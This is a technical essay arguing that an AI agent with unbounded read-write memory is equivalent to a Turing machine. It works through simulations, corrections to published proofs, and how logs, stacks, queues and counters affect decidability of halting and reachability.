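# Why an agent with unbounded read-write memory is equivalent to a Turing machine, and what follows for halting and safety

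## What is an agent here, and what is a Turing machine?

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of computation with a fixed, finite number of control states and a tape of cells. It reads, writes and moves along the tape one cell at a time, and more tape is always available. Alan Turing introduced it in 1936, and it remains the standard definition of what an algorithm can compute. In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in an observation, consults its memory, changes that memory and acts. Examples include a thermostat that keeps a log and a language model (a program trained to continue text) that browses the web and saves notes to a file. An agent with unlimited memory that it can freely read and write can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. No algorithm can answer certain questions about Turing machines, and no algorithm can answer them about such an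 agent either.

### A person with paper

In the 1930s a computer was a person who calculated by following rules. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted to prove that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. This required an exact account of "mechanical procedure", which he developed by analyzing what a human computer does.

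The person works on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book. Turing drops the second dimension as inessential, which leaves a strip of squares that never runs out. The symbols come from a finite alphabet, because among infinitely many symbols some would differ so little that nobody could tell them apart. This doesn't limit what the person can write, since a sequence of symbols can replace one complicated symbol, as the digits of 17 do. The person sees at most B squares at once and can shift attention by at most L squares in one step, where B and L are fixed. The person has finitely many "states of mind", and the current state of mind and the symbols in view determine the next step.

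A reader who seems to jump straight to a labelled place in a document is carrying out a small computation made of short steps, so the jump is consistent with the limit on shifting attention. Turing gives the example of a mathematical paper so long that it contains a Theorem 157767733443477. To find that theorem, a reader has to compare its number with others figure by figure, perhaps ticking off digits in pencil.

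Turing's case for finitely many states of mind is shakier. He repeats his argument about symbols, saying that if there were infinitely many states, some would be too close together to keep distinct. *Turing Machines*, a set of Harvey Mudd College course notes, calls this "perhaps the least convincing" of his arguments. But Turing also gave a version that avoids states of mind. Suppose the person does one step per sitting, then goes away and forgets everything. Before leaving, the person must write a note with enough instructions to do the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape then fix the whole state of the work, and a rule leads from one written state to the next. I think most readers would grant that this is a better premise than a count of possible thoughts. It is also a fairly good description of a language model that starts each call with no memory of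 earlier ones and reads its own notes.

This person is already an agent with a finite control and an unbounded store. The states of mind are the control, which has a fixed number of states and picks the next step. The paper is the store, the memory outside the control. Both words come from Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where the store of a digital computer corresponds to the human computer's paper, including the paper that carries the book of rules. However, the person has no outside world to interact with. Nothing new arrives once the calculation has begun, and the only possible act is to write. In 1936 Turing mentioned "choice machines", which stop and wait for an outside operator to choose, but he set them aside.

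### The agent loop

*Are Agents Just Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current AI agents as a loop of perception, reasoning, action and memory, in which a language model usually does the reasoning. A proof needs a more precise loop, and five steps are enough: observe, read, decide, write, act.

At each turn the agent receives one observation o from a finite set. It reads the symbol s in the current cell of its store. Its control, which is in some state q, then looks up a single entry in a finite table:

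δ(q, o, s) = (q′, s′, m, a)

The agent writes s′ over s, moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, as m specifies, performs the action a, and begins the next turn in state q′. A web page is longer than one symbol, so the agent reads it piece by piece. However long the agent runs, the table δ stays the same size and only the store can grow.

A configuration is a complete snapshot of the agent: its control state, the contents of its store and its current position in the store. The configuration and the next observation together determine the next configuration. *Neural Paging* (2026) uses nearly the same definition for agents built on language models, but adds the text currently in the model's context as a component. A trace is the sequence of observations and actions that an outsider sees during a run.

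Turing's 1950 paper describes a simple machine whose current observation and action don't always reveal its configuration. A wheel clicks through a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. The lever is the observation, the lamp is the action, and the configuration is the wheel's position. If the wheel starts in the first position and the lever is left free for two seconds and then held, the trace reads free/off, free/off, held/on. The first two entries are identical, although the wheel is in a different position each time.

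### The Turing machine

Take away the observations and the actions, and the agent's table shrinks to the transition rule of a Turing machine:

δ(q, s) = (q′, s′, m)

Each rule of a Turing machine maps a state and a scanned symbol to a new state, a new symbol and a move left or right. Modern definitions add a state in which the machine halts. The small adding machine below comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*. It represents the number n as n + 1 consecutive ones and separates two numbers with a 0.

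| State | Scanning 0 | Scanning 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | (does not occur) | write 0, go right, q2 |
| q2 | write 1, go right, q3 | write 1, go right, q2 |
| q3 | write 0, go right, q4 | write 1, go left, q3 |
| q4 | (does not occur) | write 0, go right, halt |

To add 1 and 1, the machine starts on the tape 11011. With the state written just before the scanned cell, its successive configurations are:

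q1 11011 → 0 q2 1011 → 01 q2 011 → 011 q3 11 → 01 q3 111 → 0 q3 1111 → q3 01111 → 0 q4 1111 → 00 halt 111

The three remaining ones stand for 2. The machine filled the gap between the blocks and then removed the two surplus ones. The same four states can add numbers of any size, but larger numbers take up more tape.

### Unbounded does not mean infinite

Textbooks often give the machine an infinite tape. If all but a finite stretch of the tape starts out blank, it holds only a finite amount of data at any step. The machine writes on one cell per step, so if the input fills n cells, at most n + t cells can hold anything after t steps. Turing wrote in 1950 that only a finite part of the store is in use at any one time, and that "we can imagine more and more being added as required". Unbounded memory here means memory that is finite at every moment but has no limit fixed in advance.

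The tape must start with only finitely many symbols on it. If it started with infinitely many, they could list answers that no algorithm can produce, and a trivial machine could look them up.

An agent whose memory has a fixed limit is weaker than a Turing machine. It is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, a transition rule and no other memory. For example, suppose an agent has two control states and a notebook of three cells, each holding 0 or 1. The notebook has 2³ = 8 possible contents, and the agent can be at any of 3 cells in either of 2 states, so there are 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 configurations. A control with one state for each configuration can do the same work without a notebook. In general, k cells and an alphabet of g symbols turn a control with c states into one with c × k × gᵏ states. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to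 a language model that can see only a fixed length of text, treating the possible texts as the states.

The resulting automaton can be enormous. Turing calculated that 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits, have 10^150,000 possible contents. But it is still finite, and no finite automaton can check whether a string consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. An automaton with k states can be given k + 1 different starts, from 0 zeros to k zeros, so at least two of them must leave it in the same state. If the same ones then follow both starts, it must accept both strings or reject both, even when only one has equal numbers of zeros and ones. A Turing machine can do the check by going back and forth over its tape, crossing off one zero and one one each time.

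### What an algorithm can settle

A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, on every input. "Is n a prime number?" is decidable because trying every possible smaller divisor always comes to an end. For 91, the search finds 7. The word "decidable" applies to a whole family of cases. A single yes-or-no case is always trivially decidable, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

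For some questions, an algorithm can confirm every yes but not every no. One example is whether a given machine, started on a blank tape, ever prints a 0. We can run the machine and answer yes if it prints one. If it is still running after a million steps without printing a 0, it may print one on the next step, so watching alone doesn't justify answering no. The machines that print a 0 form a recognizable set, meaning that some algorithm answers yes for exactly the machines in the set and may run forever on the others. Turing proved in 1936 that this question is not decidable.

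"Run it and watch" assumes that one fixed procedure can run any machine. Turing built such a universal machine by writing machines down as text. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print 0, move right and go to state 2" becomes the string DADDCRDAA, and a whole machine becomes a list of such strings. The universal machine keeps this list on its own tape beside a record of the other machine's current configuration. It searches for the rule that matches, writes out the next configuration and repeats. Its own control stays the same whichever machine it runs. Similarly, a person who inspects only an agent's control may learn very little, because the program that matters can be in the agent's memory.

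A reduction is a computable translation of one question into another that preserves the answer. For example, the halting problem, the question of whether a given machine ever stops on a given input, can be reduced to the question of whether a machine ever prints a 0. The translation replaces every 0 in the original machine's rules and input with a new symbol, then adds a last step that prints a 0 just when the original machine would stop. The altered machine prints a 0 exactly if the original halts, so an algorithm that decided printing would also decide halting. Since no algorithm decides halting, none decides printing on arbitrary inputs. To show that a new question is undecidable, we translate a question already known to be undecidable into the new one, not the other way around.

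"Algorithm" here means a Turing machine. The usual justification is the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method, roughly, as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with paper and pencil and no ingenuity. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "effective method" is an informal idea. The equivalence between agents and Turing machines does not depend on the thesis. It is an ordinary theorem, because both agents and Turing machines have exact definitions.

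### The claim

An agent with a finite control and a store that it can read, rewrite and extend without limit can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, because each can reproduce the other's configurations step by step. The proof relies on conditions on the store, the control and the environment, and a system that doesn't meet them may be weaker or stronger. When they hold, no algorithm can determine, for every such agent, whether it will ever halt, and many questions about whether an agent will ever do some forbidden thing are undecidable for the same reason. A fixed limit on memory or time makes these questions decidable, though answering them may take more computation than is practical. Undecidability rules out a single checker that is right about every agent, but people can still prove things about a particular agent, or build agents restricted enough for a checker to work on them.

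## How do an agent and a Turing machine simulate each other?

One system simulates another if it reproduces the other's configurations step by step under a fixed encoding. Proving the equivalence requires two constructions, one that turns any Turing machine into an agent and one that turns any agent into a Turing machine. The proof that each construction works relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

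### From machine to agent

Take any Turing machine, with its rule δ(q, s) = (q′, s′, m). We use the agent's store as the tape, cell for cell, and the machine's table as the agent's decision rule. An agent also has observations and actions, which a Turing machine lacks, so we give it a single uninformative observation, "tick", and two actions, "wait" and "stop". Its table is then

δ(q, tick, s) = (q′, s′, m, a)

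where q′, s′ and m come from the machine's table. The action a is "stop" if q′ is the halting state and "wait" otherwise.

The invariant is that after t turns the agent has the same control state, store contents and position as the machine after t steps. This is true for t = 0 if the agent starts with the machine's input in its store. Suppose it is true for some t. Then both systems are in the same state and scanning the same symbol, so they look up the same entry, write the same symbol in the same cell and move the same way. The other cells don't change, so the invariant is true for t + 1 and, by induction, for every t. The agent therefore halts at the same step as the machine, or runs forever if the machine does.

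The induction needs the remark about the other cells, though it's easy to skip. Lederer (2026), in *How to Verify a Turing Machine with Dafny*, stresses that what stays unchanged in a step is as important as what changes. Lederer used Dafny, a program that checks proofs about other programs, to verify two small teaching machines, one that checks whether parentheses match and one that checks whether a string's length is a power of two. Even for these, the invariants were so large that Lederer considers them practically impossible to find and check by hand. The simulation invariant is much simpler because it requires only that two systems agree, so we can prove that an agent imitates a machine without knowing what the machine does.

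This simulation costs one turn for each step and one cell of store for each cell of tape.

### Adding one in binary

To add one to a binary number, start at the right-hand end, turn each 1 into a 0 until you reach a 0 or run out of digits, and write a 1 there. A Turing machine can do this with one working state, "carry":

| State | Scanning 1 | Scanning 0 | Scanning a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | write 0, go left, carry | write 1, go left, halt | write 1, go left, halt |

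The last column handles numbers like 111, which becomes 1000. The machine turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) in three steps. In the configurations below, the state is again written just before the scanned cell.

| Step | Machine's configuration | Agent reads | Agent writes | Agent moves | Action | Agent's state, store and position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 carry 1 | | | | | carry, 1011, cell 4 |
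| 1 | 10 carry 10 | 1 | 0 | left | wait | carry, 1010, cell 3 |
| 2 | 1 carry 000 | 1 | 0 | left | wait | carry, 1000, cell 2 |
| 3 | halt 1100 | 0 | 1 | left | stop | halt, 1100, cell 1 |

In every row, the machine's configuration and the agent's contain the same information. The cell numbers are only for the reader, since neither table includes them.

### From agent to machine

The other direction takes more work, because an agent's decision rule may be a long program instead of a table that someone has written out. We build a Turing machine with three tapes, each with its own head. The input tape holds the observations in order, the store tape holds a copy of the agent's store, and the work tape is scratch space for computing the decision rule. For each turn of the agent, the machine does the following:

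1. It reads the next observation o on the input tape and the symbol s under the store head.
2. It computes δ(q, o, s) = (q′, s′, m, a) on the work tape. The machine's own control keeps track of the agent's state q.
3. It writes s′ on the store tape and moves the store head as m specifies.
4. It replaces o on the input tape with the pair (o, a) and moves on to the next observation.
5. It wipes the work tape and replaces q with q′.

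Here the invariant is that after t turns, the machine's control holds the agent's current state, the store tape and its head match the agent's store and position, the work tape is blank, and the first t cells of the input tape hold the agent's trace. If the invariant holds after t turns, the machine computes the decision rule from the same three values as the agent and makes the same changes, so the invariant also holds after t + 1 turns.

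Because the control is finite, there are finitely many combinations of q, o and s. The decision rule produces an answer for each of them in finite time, so there is a maximum number of steps, c, that the machine needs to simulate one turn. Simulating t turns therefore takes at most c × t steps. For some agents c may be enormous, but it doesn't grow as the run gets longer. If the decision rule is small enough to write out as a table, the machine can keep the table in its control and doesn't need the work tape.

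Here all the observations are on the tape from the start. If the world reacts to what the agent does, the machine has to compute the world's reactions too, which it can do only if they are computable.

### One tape instead of three

Section 1 defined a Turing machine with a single tape, so we still have to reduce our three tapes to one. The standard method, which *Single-tape and Multi-tape Turing machines through the lens of the Grossone methodology* (2013) summarizes, divides one tape into parallel tracks. A machine with k tapes needs k tracks for the symbols and k for marks that show where the heads are, so our three tapes become six tracks. To carry out one step, the single head sweeps across the used part of the tape and collects the three marked symbols. It then sweeps back, writes the new symbols and shifts the marks.

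The used part grows by at most a few cells per step, so each sweep takes on the order of n + t steps, where n is the length of the input. When t is at least n, the run takes on the order of t² steps. A thousand steps on three tapes would take roughly a million on one. The alphabet also grows, because each cell now holds a column of entries. If each original tape uses only 0, 1 and blank, there are (2 × 3)³ = 216 possible columns.

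A slowdown from t to t² steps doesn't change what the machine can compute, but it could matter for an agent that has to keep up with its environment. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) studies machines that must process one input symbol per step. Their memory consists of "clocks", which are counters that the control moves up and down without seeing their values. At each step, the control gets back what it recorded the last time a counter had its current value. A counter's value corresponds to a position on a tape, and the record corresponds to the symbol in that cell. The paper proves that, with one unbounded clock for each work tape, these machines can match any Turing machine that works at this pace, without falling behind.

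However, when no extra steps are allowed, each additional tape makes new tasks possible. No number of tapes is enough to multiply two numbers digit by digit as the digits arrive. He and Wu point out that the machine can multiply if it is allowed extra steps. The equivalence between agents and Turing machines likewise assumes that the agent has as much time as it needs to answer.

### What published constructions cost

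Two recent papers calculate the computing resources that agents built on language models need. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an agent for any given Turing machine. The agent has two transformers (the type of neural network behind language models), a memory and four simple tools. One transformer decides whether to stop and the other carries out the next machine step. A run of t machine steps takes at most t + 1 cycles, because the agent checks for the halting state once more at the end. The memory needs space on the order of t + n, plus the logarithm of the number of machine states. The time per cycle isn't fixed, because the transformer that decides whether to stop receives the whole memory, and a direct implementation rereads all of it on each cycle.

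*Neural Paging* divides the tape into blocks of B tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) and labels each block with its address. It assumes that the agent can fetch any block by address in a fixed number of queries. Simulating T machine steps then takes on the order of T × B² attention operations, in which the model compares pairs of tokens. The paper treats B as a constant and simplifies this to T. I think this is unjustified for an unbounded tape, because a block of B tokens has room for at most V^B different addresses, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A longer tape needs longer addresses, so B has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of blocks.

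### A head position in a finite control

A growing address caused a more serious problem in an earlier proof. Koohestani and colleagues published theirs in October 2025 as Theorem D.1 of *Are Agents Just Automata?*, which defines an agent with unbounded memory almost exactly as a Turing machine. Most of the proof therefore matches the parts of one to the parts of the other, and the first construction above is short for the same reason. The theorem is correct for agents that fit this definition, but actual agents may not. A coding assistant that keeps notes in a folder fits only if the folder returns exactly what the assistant wrote and always has room for another note, and if the loop can run for as long as the computation needs.

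The proof also mistakenly gives the agent infinitely many states, although the definition requires a finite set. To simulate a Turing machine, it uses states of the form (q, i), where q is the machine's state and i is an integer giving the head's position. An agent with infinitely many control states could do things that no Turing machine can. For example, it could count the i ones in its input, end in state i, and look up in row i of an infinite table whether the i-th Turing machine halts on a blank tape.

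Deleting i fixes this. The agent can move left or right from wherever it is, as it did when adding one to 1011, so its table needs no cell numbers. The position is still part of the configuration, which can grow. He and Wu observe that a Turing machine never reads its head's position, which is why a single finite table works on tapes of every length.

*Computability of Agentic Systems* removes even the control state. Its agent's memory is made of linked nodes, and the agent sees only the current node and a limited number of its neighbours. To simulate a Turing machine, the agent links the nodes in a line and records in each one a tape symbol, a machine state and the direction in which it last left that node. The machine's current state is in the node the agent has just come from, so the agent has to work out which neighbour that was. If it last left the current node going left, it must have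 come back from the left, because it can't jump over nodes, and the node it came from must record "right". The previous node is therefore always the neighbour whose recorded direction is the opposite of the current node's.

In the binary example, the agent writes "carry" and "left" in cell 4 and moves left. Unvisited cells need a starting direction that points towards the cell where the agent began, so cells 2 and 3 both contain "right". When the agent is on cell 3, cell 4 is the neighbour with the opposite direction, so the agent reads "carry" there.

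The October proof is also inconsistent about the input, which it sometimes puts on a separate tape and sometimes in the memory. Either works, but a proof should use one and show how to convert the other to it. If the digits of 1011 arrive as observations, the agent needs another state, "copy", in which it writes each digit and moves right. When it observes "end", it moves one cell left and switches to "carry". Copying the number takes five turns, and adding one takes three more.

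### Which sets of traces can an agent have?

In January 2026 Koohestani and colleagues published a rewritten version, *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, which compares agents and machines by their traces. In Theorem 6.2 they claim that if an agent has an unbounded store it can read and write freely, its set of finite traces is recognizable. They also claim the converse, that every recognizable set of finite sequences of observation-action pairs is the trace set of some such agent.

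The first claim is right because a Turing machine can go through all the agent's possible finite runs, shortest first, and accept if it finds the given trace.

The converse, that every recognizable set of observation-action sequences is the trace set of some agent, is false as stated. An agent's trace set contains every prefix of its members, because the agent produces each prefix on the way to the full trace. Let x and y be two observation-action pairs, and let the set L contain only the sequence xy. L is decidable, and therefore recognizable. But any agent that produces xy also has x and the empty trace among its traces, so L is not the trace set of any agent.

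The claim still doesn't hold when restricted to sets that contain all their prefixes. In the paper's definition, every step of a run has both an observation and an action. If each step is a single table lookup with finitely many options, we can decide whether a sequence of n observation-action pairs is a trace by trying all the options for n steps. The agent's trace set is therefore decidable, but many recognizable sets are not. For example, suppose the agent observes i ones followed by a question mark, and may answer "yes" only if the i-th Turing machine halts on a blank tape. The agent would have only i + 1 lookups to determine whether that machine halts.

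The agent therefore needs to be able to compute silently before it acts. Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg (2011), in *Reactive Turing Machines*, have a suitable model: a Turing machine in which each transition either carries a visible action or is silent. The agent must also be able to choose among several actions, since a deterministic agent always responds to the same history in the same way. With silent steps and choice, the corrected statement is:

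**A set of finite traces is the trace set of some agent with an unbounded store exactly when it is recognizable, contains the empty trace, and contains every prefix of each of its members.**

We have already seen why every trace set has these properties. For the converse, take a set L with these properties and an algorithm that recognizes L. The agent keeps its trace so far, w, in its store. When it receives an observation o, it picks an action a and internally runs the algorithm on w followed by (o, a). It performs a only if the algorithm accepts, and otherwise it never acts again. All its traces are therefore in L. It can also produce any member of L, because every prefix of that member is also in L and the agent can pick the right action each time.

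We can also keep the claim about all recognizable sets if we count only completed traces. The agent may take any action in response to each observation, and it records both. It may choose to finish at any point, when it runs the recognizer for L on its record and performs a special action, "done", if the recognizer accepts. The traces that end in "done", with that last step removed, are exactly the members of L. This is probably the intended statement, because the paper's proof sketch equates feasible traces with acceptance by a Turing machine, and a Turing machine's language contains only the inputs it accepts, not every partial computation.

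### The same language, function or traces

Two systems recognize the same language if they accept the same inputs. They compute the same function if they also give the same output for each input. The difference matters little for deciding which tasks a class of systems can perform. Suppose an agent can recognize the pairs (x, y) for which y = f(x). Another agent can then compute f(x) by running the recognizer on (x, y) for every possible y in parallel, a few steps at a time, and outputting the y it accepts.

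Having the same traces is a stricter requirement than computing the same function. Suppose two agents both turn 1011 into 1100, but one sends an email while doing so. They compute the same function, but only one satisfies the rule "never send an email". Equivalence based only on inputs and outputs doesn't distinguish them, so it isn't enough for questions about safety. The three-tape machine above does distinguish them, because it records each action beside its observation.

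Two agents with the same traces can still differ in when they make their choices. Suppose one agent opens a file and can then either save or delete it, while another decides which of the two it will allow as it opens the file. Both have the traces "open, save" and "open, delete", but after the second agent opens a file, the user may be unable to save it. Baeten and colleagues therefore compare systems using branching bisimilarity, a relation that takes into account which options remain open at each point. In one of their examples, every complete trace is one or more a's followed by a b or a c. A finite automaton can recognize this set of traces. Along one branch, however, the system can settle on b or c after x steps only if the x-th program in a fixed list halts on every input. No Turing machine can offer the same options at the same points, even though one can produce the same traces.

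### An agent for each machine, or one agent for all

The first construction gives a different agent for each Turing machine, because the machine's table becomes the agent's decision rule. The theorem of Qiao and colleagues also builds a different agent for each machine, with the same four tools but different transformers, whose width grows with the number of states times the number of tape symbols. Results like these show that a class of agents is Turing-complete. The October version by Koohestani and colleagues uses the term "universal computer" for an agent that simulates one given machine, but a universal agent has to simulate every machine without changing its control.

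Even if each system has its own simulator, there may be no universal simulator. For example, every finite automaton can simulate itself, but no single finite automaton can simulate them all. A simulator with k states, even after reading a description of the automaton to simulate, can't simulate one that counts its input symbols modulo k + 1, because it would have to distinguish k + 1 counts with only k states.

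We can get a universal agent by applying the first construction to a universal Turing machine. If this agent's store contains the number 1011 and the rules for adding one, it will produce 1100. It runs more slowly than an agent built just to add one, because it has to search the list of rules at every simulated step.

Whether a universal agent exists for agents that interact with the world can depend on how equivalence is defined. Baeten and colleagues prove that no reactive Turing machine can simulate all the others under the strictest equivalence they use, which doesn't allow the simulator to add endless silent loops. Each machine has a maximum number B of options in any configuration, so it can't simulate a machine that offers B + 1 non-equivalent options in one configuration. If the simulator may add endless silent loops, a universal machine exists. Even under the strict equivalence,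 one machine can simulate all machines with at most a fixed number of options per configuration. These include deterministic agents that share a finite set of observations and actions, because the number of possible observations limits their options in any configuration.

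## Which kinds of memory access are enough?

The simulations above used a tape, but an agent may have a log, a list of unfinished sub-tasks, a message queue or a database, each of which allows different operations. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Koohestani and colleagues give three conditions that make a memory equivalent to a tape: unlimited capacity, the ability to read any part of it and the ability to write any part of it. These conditions are sufficient, because an agent can use such a memory as a tape, one cell at a time, but they are stronger than necessary. A Turing machine can't jump to an arbitrary cell, and several memories with much stricter rules than a tape are still enough.

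The access rule also affects whether we can work out which control states an agent might reach. The reachability problem is to decide whether some sequence of observations leads a given agent, from a given starting store, to a given control state, such as one in which it deletes a file. An algorithm that solved this problem for every agent with a tape would also solve the halting problem, because the given state could be the halting state.

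### Logs and read-only texts

Suppose an agent adds every action to an unlimited log but never reads the log. Its next state depends only on its current state and observation, so it is a finite automaton that leaves a growing record. We can find out which control states it can reach by drawing the states as a graph and following the arrows.

An agent with a finite control and no store can go back and forth in a read-only text, such as a manual, but it recognizes only what some finite automaton can recognize in a single pass from left to right. Automata theorists have known this since 1959. Automata with no store are an exception, since the ability to reread an input without storing it generally makes an automaton stronger, as Engelfriet (1979) points out in *Two-Way Automata and Checking Automata*.

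A single pass is enough because a table can replace the rereading. Suppose the control has k states, and consider the part of the text to the left of some point. The table lists the state in which the head first leaves this part and, for each state in which it might come back, the state in which it leaves again. Each of these k + 1 entries is one of the k states or "never", so there are at most (k + 1)^(k + 1) tables. That is at most 27 tables for two control states and about 285 billion for ten. When we extend the part by one symbol, we can compute the new table from the old one, because the old table gives the state in which the head returns if it goes left from the new cell. A one-way automaton can therefore use the tables as its states.

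The same tables settle a less obvious case, in which the agent can reread its log with a single head but can write only at the end. *On multiply-exponential write-once Turing machines* (Zielenkiewicz, Schubert and Chrząszcz, 2014) shows that a machine with this restriction is not universal. The proof works by shortening the tape, cutting out stretches that make no difference to later runs, and it follows that an algorithm using polynomial memory can decide whether the machine accepts. The table argument gives a stronger result if all the input is in the log at the start. After each write, the state in which the head next reaches the end depends only on the current state and table. Since there are finitely many of both, the machine is equivalent to a finite automaton, however long its log gets.

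If observations keep arriving while the head moves, the agent can use the head's position to count. For example, it can log each 0 it observes and then step back one cell for each 1, which checks whether there were as many 0s as 1s. Reachability is still decidable because there are still only finitely many tables, though each table entry now has to list every state in which the head could return and every state it could pass through on the way.

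### One stack

A stack is a memory in which the agent sees only the top item and can either remove it or add another above it. It suits an agent that splits a task into sub-tasks, because the agent finishes the newest sub-task first and then returns to the task that started it. *Computability of Agentic Systems* proves that an agent working this way, with a limited context and a limited number of sub-tasks under each task, is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with one stack. If the agent can set up several sub-tasks and then choose which to pursue, it is equivalent to a nondeterministic pushdown automaton.

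A pushdown automaton can check that a string has some 0s followed by equally many 1s by adding an item to its stack for each 0 and removing an item for each 1. It can't then check for the same number of 2s, because it has used up its record of the 0s. In general, it can reach an old item only by discarding everything above it.

This restriction makes reachability decidable even though the stack can grow without limit. The algorithm collects triples (p, X, q), each meaning that an agent that starts sub-task X in state p can finish it in state q. It begins with the sub-tasks that can finish in one step. Suppose a rule lets the agent, in state p on sub-task X, start sub-task Y in state p′ and continue with Z afterwards. If the algorithm already has (p′, Y, r) and (r, Z, q), it adds (p, X, q). It repeats this until it finds no new triples. With ten control states and five kinds of sub-task, there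 are at most 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 triples, so the search must end. The algorithm then follows the agent's rules from the start, both looking inside each sub-task and using the triples to skip past the ones that can finish, without ever storing the whole stack.

### Limits set by the input or the address

A Turing machine whose tape can grow only to a fixed multiple of the input's length is called a linear bounded automaton. It can check whether an input has equal numbers of zeros, ones and twos by crossing off one of each on every pass, which a machine with one stack can't do. But like the agent with the three-cell notebook, it has only finitely many configurations on any given input. If it runs for more steps than it has configurations, it has repeated one and will loop forever.

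Reachability is therefore decidable for a given input, but no algorithm can decide in general whether *any* input leads to a given state. A linear bounded automaton can check whether its input is the complete record of a halting run of a particular Turing machine by comparing each configuration in the record with the next. The automaton accepts some input exactly if that Turing machine halts, so an algorithm that decided whether any input leads to the "accept" state would solve the halting problem.

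The length of its addresses can also limit a store. If every address is 32 bits long, there are at most 2³² cells, or about 4.3 billion. If each cell also has a fixed size, the agent is a finite automaton, however quickly it can jump between cells. The fixed cell size matters because a few cells that can each hold a number of any size may be enough for a Turing machine.

### Two stacks or one queue

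With a second stack, the agent no longer has to throw items away, because it can move them to the other stack. To simulate a tape, it keeps the cells to the left of the head on one stack, with the nearest on top, and the scanned cell and everything to its right on the other. Take the machine from the previous section that adds one to 1011. At the start, the left stack holds 101 and the right stack holds 1. The agent replaces the 1 on the right stack with 0, then moves the top item of the left stack across. Now the left stack holds 10 and the right stack holds 10, which matches the configuration "10 carry 10". Each machine step takes only a few stack operations.

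This is why Koohestani and colleagues, in the October paper, classify agents with nested sub-tasks as pushdown automata only if no parallel subroutines interleave their stacks. Without this condition, two planners with one stack each, under one control, could together simulate a Turing machine.

One queue is also enough. In a queue, the agent removes items from the front and adds them at the back. It can store the whole tape there, with brackets around the scanned symbol and # for the end:

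1 0 1 (1) #

For each machine step, the agent passes the whole queue through its control, from front to back. It always holds one symbol back, in case the head has to move left onto it. Here it holds the second 1 when it takes out (1). The machine's rule is to write 0 and go left, so the agent puts back (1) and then 0. After a full round, the queue is:

1 0 (1) 0 #

If the head moves off either end, the agent inserts a blank. Each round takes on the order of n + t operations, where n is the input length and t is the number of steps so far, so the slowdown is similar to that of simulating a three-tape machine on a single tape.

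Even a separate control is unnecessary. In a tag system, the first letter of a string determines which word to add at the end, and the system then deletes a fixed number of letters from the front. Minsky (1961), in *Recursive Unsolvability of Post's Problem of "Tag"*, proved that tag systems can simulate every Turing machine, even when they delete only six letters at each step. *Universality of TAG Systems with P-2* (1963) reduced this to two, the smallest number that works.

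The string must be able to grow. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) studies a related system that reads the first few symbols, deletes one and adds new ones at the end. If the system adds at most one symbol per step, the string never gets longer, and the system can simulate any linear bounded automaton but nothing stronger. If it can add two, it can simulate any Turing machine, even when it reads only two symbols at a time.

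An append-only log works as a queue if the agent keeps a bookmark in it and deletes each item by moving the bookmark past it, without erasing anything. This makes the log Turing-complete. With one head for both reading and writing, the log was too weak because the head loses its reading position whenever it goes to the end to write, and a finite control can't store a position in a log of unlimited length.

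### Two counters

A counter holds a whole number of any size. Minsky allowed just two instructions: add 1, or subtract 1 unless the counter is zero, in which case go to a different instruction. This test for zero lets two counters simulate any Turing machine.

We already have a simulation with two stacks, so we only need to replace the stacks with numbers. We can write a stack of zeros and ones as a binary number with an extra 1 in front. Adding a 0 on top doubles the number, and adding a 1 doubles it and adds one. Halving the number removes the top item, which is the remainder. A machine can double a counter by repeatedly subtracting 1 from it and adding 2 to a spare counter, until the first counter reaches zero. The simulation therefore uses three counters, with a and b for the stacks and c as the spare.

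Minsky's trick is to pack several counters into one number using different prime factors. We store a, b and c as

2^a × 3^b × 5^c

Every number has only one factorization into primes, so the three values can be recovered from the packed number. With a = 3, b = 1 and c = 0, the packed number is 8 × 3 = 24.

| Operation | What the machine does to 24 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to b | multiply by 3 | 72 = 2³ × 3² |
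| Subtract 1 from a | divide by 2 | 12 = 2² × 3 |
| Test whether c is zero | try to divide by 5 | remainder 4, so c is zero |

The machine uses the second real counter for arithmetic. To multiply 24 by 3, it subtracts 1 from the first counter and adds 3 to the second, 24 times, and then moves the 72 back. Increasing b from 1 to 2 this way takes 240 additions and subtractions of 1. *minsky did theory* (2009), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, works through the same trick with four counters and notes that one counter alone is not universal. One counter is equivalent to a stack with only one kind of item above a bottom marker, so the algorithm for stacks decides reachability for it.

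Simulating a whole tape takes far more operations. Minsky's own construction encodes a tape as 2^k × 3^(2^x), where k is the binary number on the tape and x is the head's position, counting from 0 at the last digit. For 1011 with the head on the last digit, this is 2¹¹ × 3 = 6,144. The Turing machine adds one in three steps and stops on the first digit of 1100, which corresponds to 2¹² × 3⁸ = 26,873,856. Those three steps take more than 26 million counter operations because the counter changes by only 1 at a time. The packed number is exponential in k, which is exponential in the length of the tape. Nobody would build an agent this way, but the result means that two counters that seem harmless can make reachability undecidable.

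The input also has to be in the right form. Minsky's program starts with 2^n instead of n and ends with 2^T(n) instead of the answer T(n), and he saw no way for two counters to convert the answer back. With a third counter, the machine can start with 1 and double it n times to get 2^n, and at the end count how many times it halves 2^T(n) to get back to 1.

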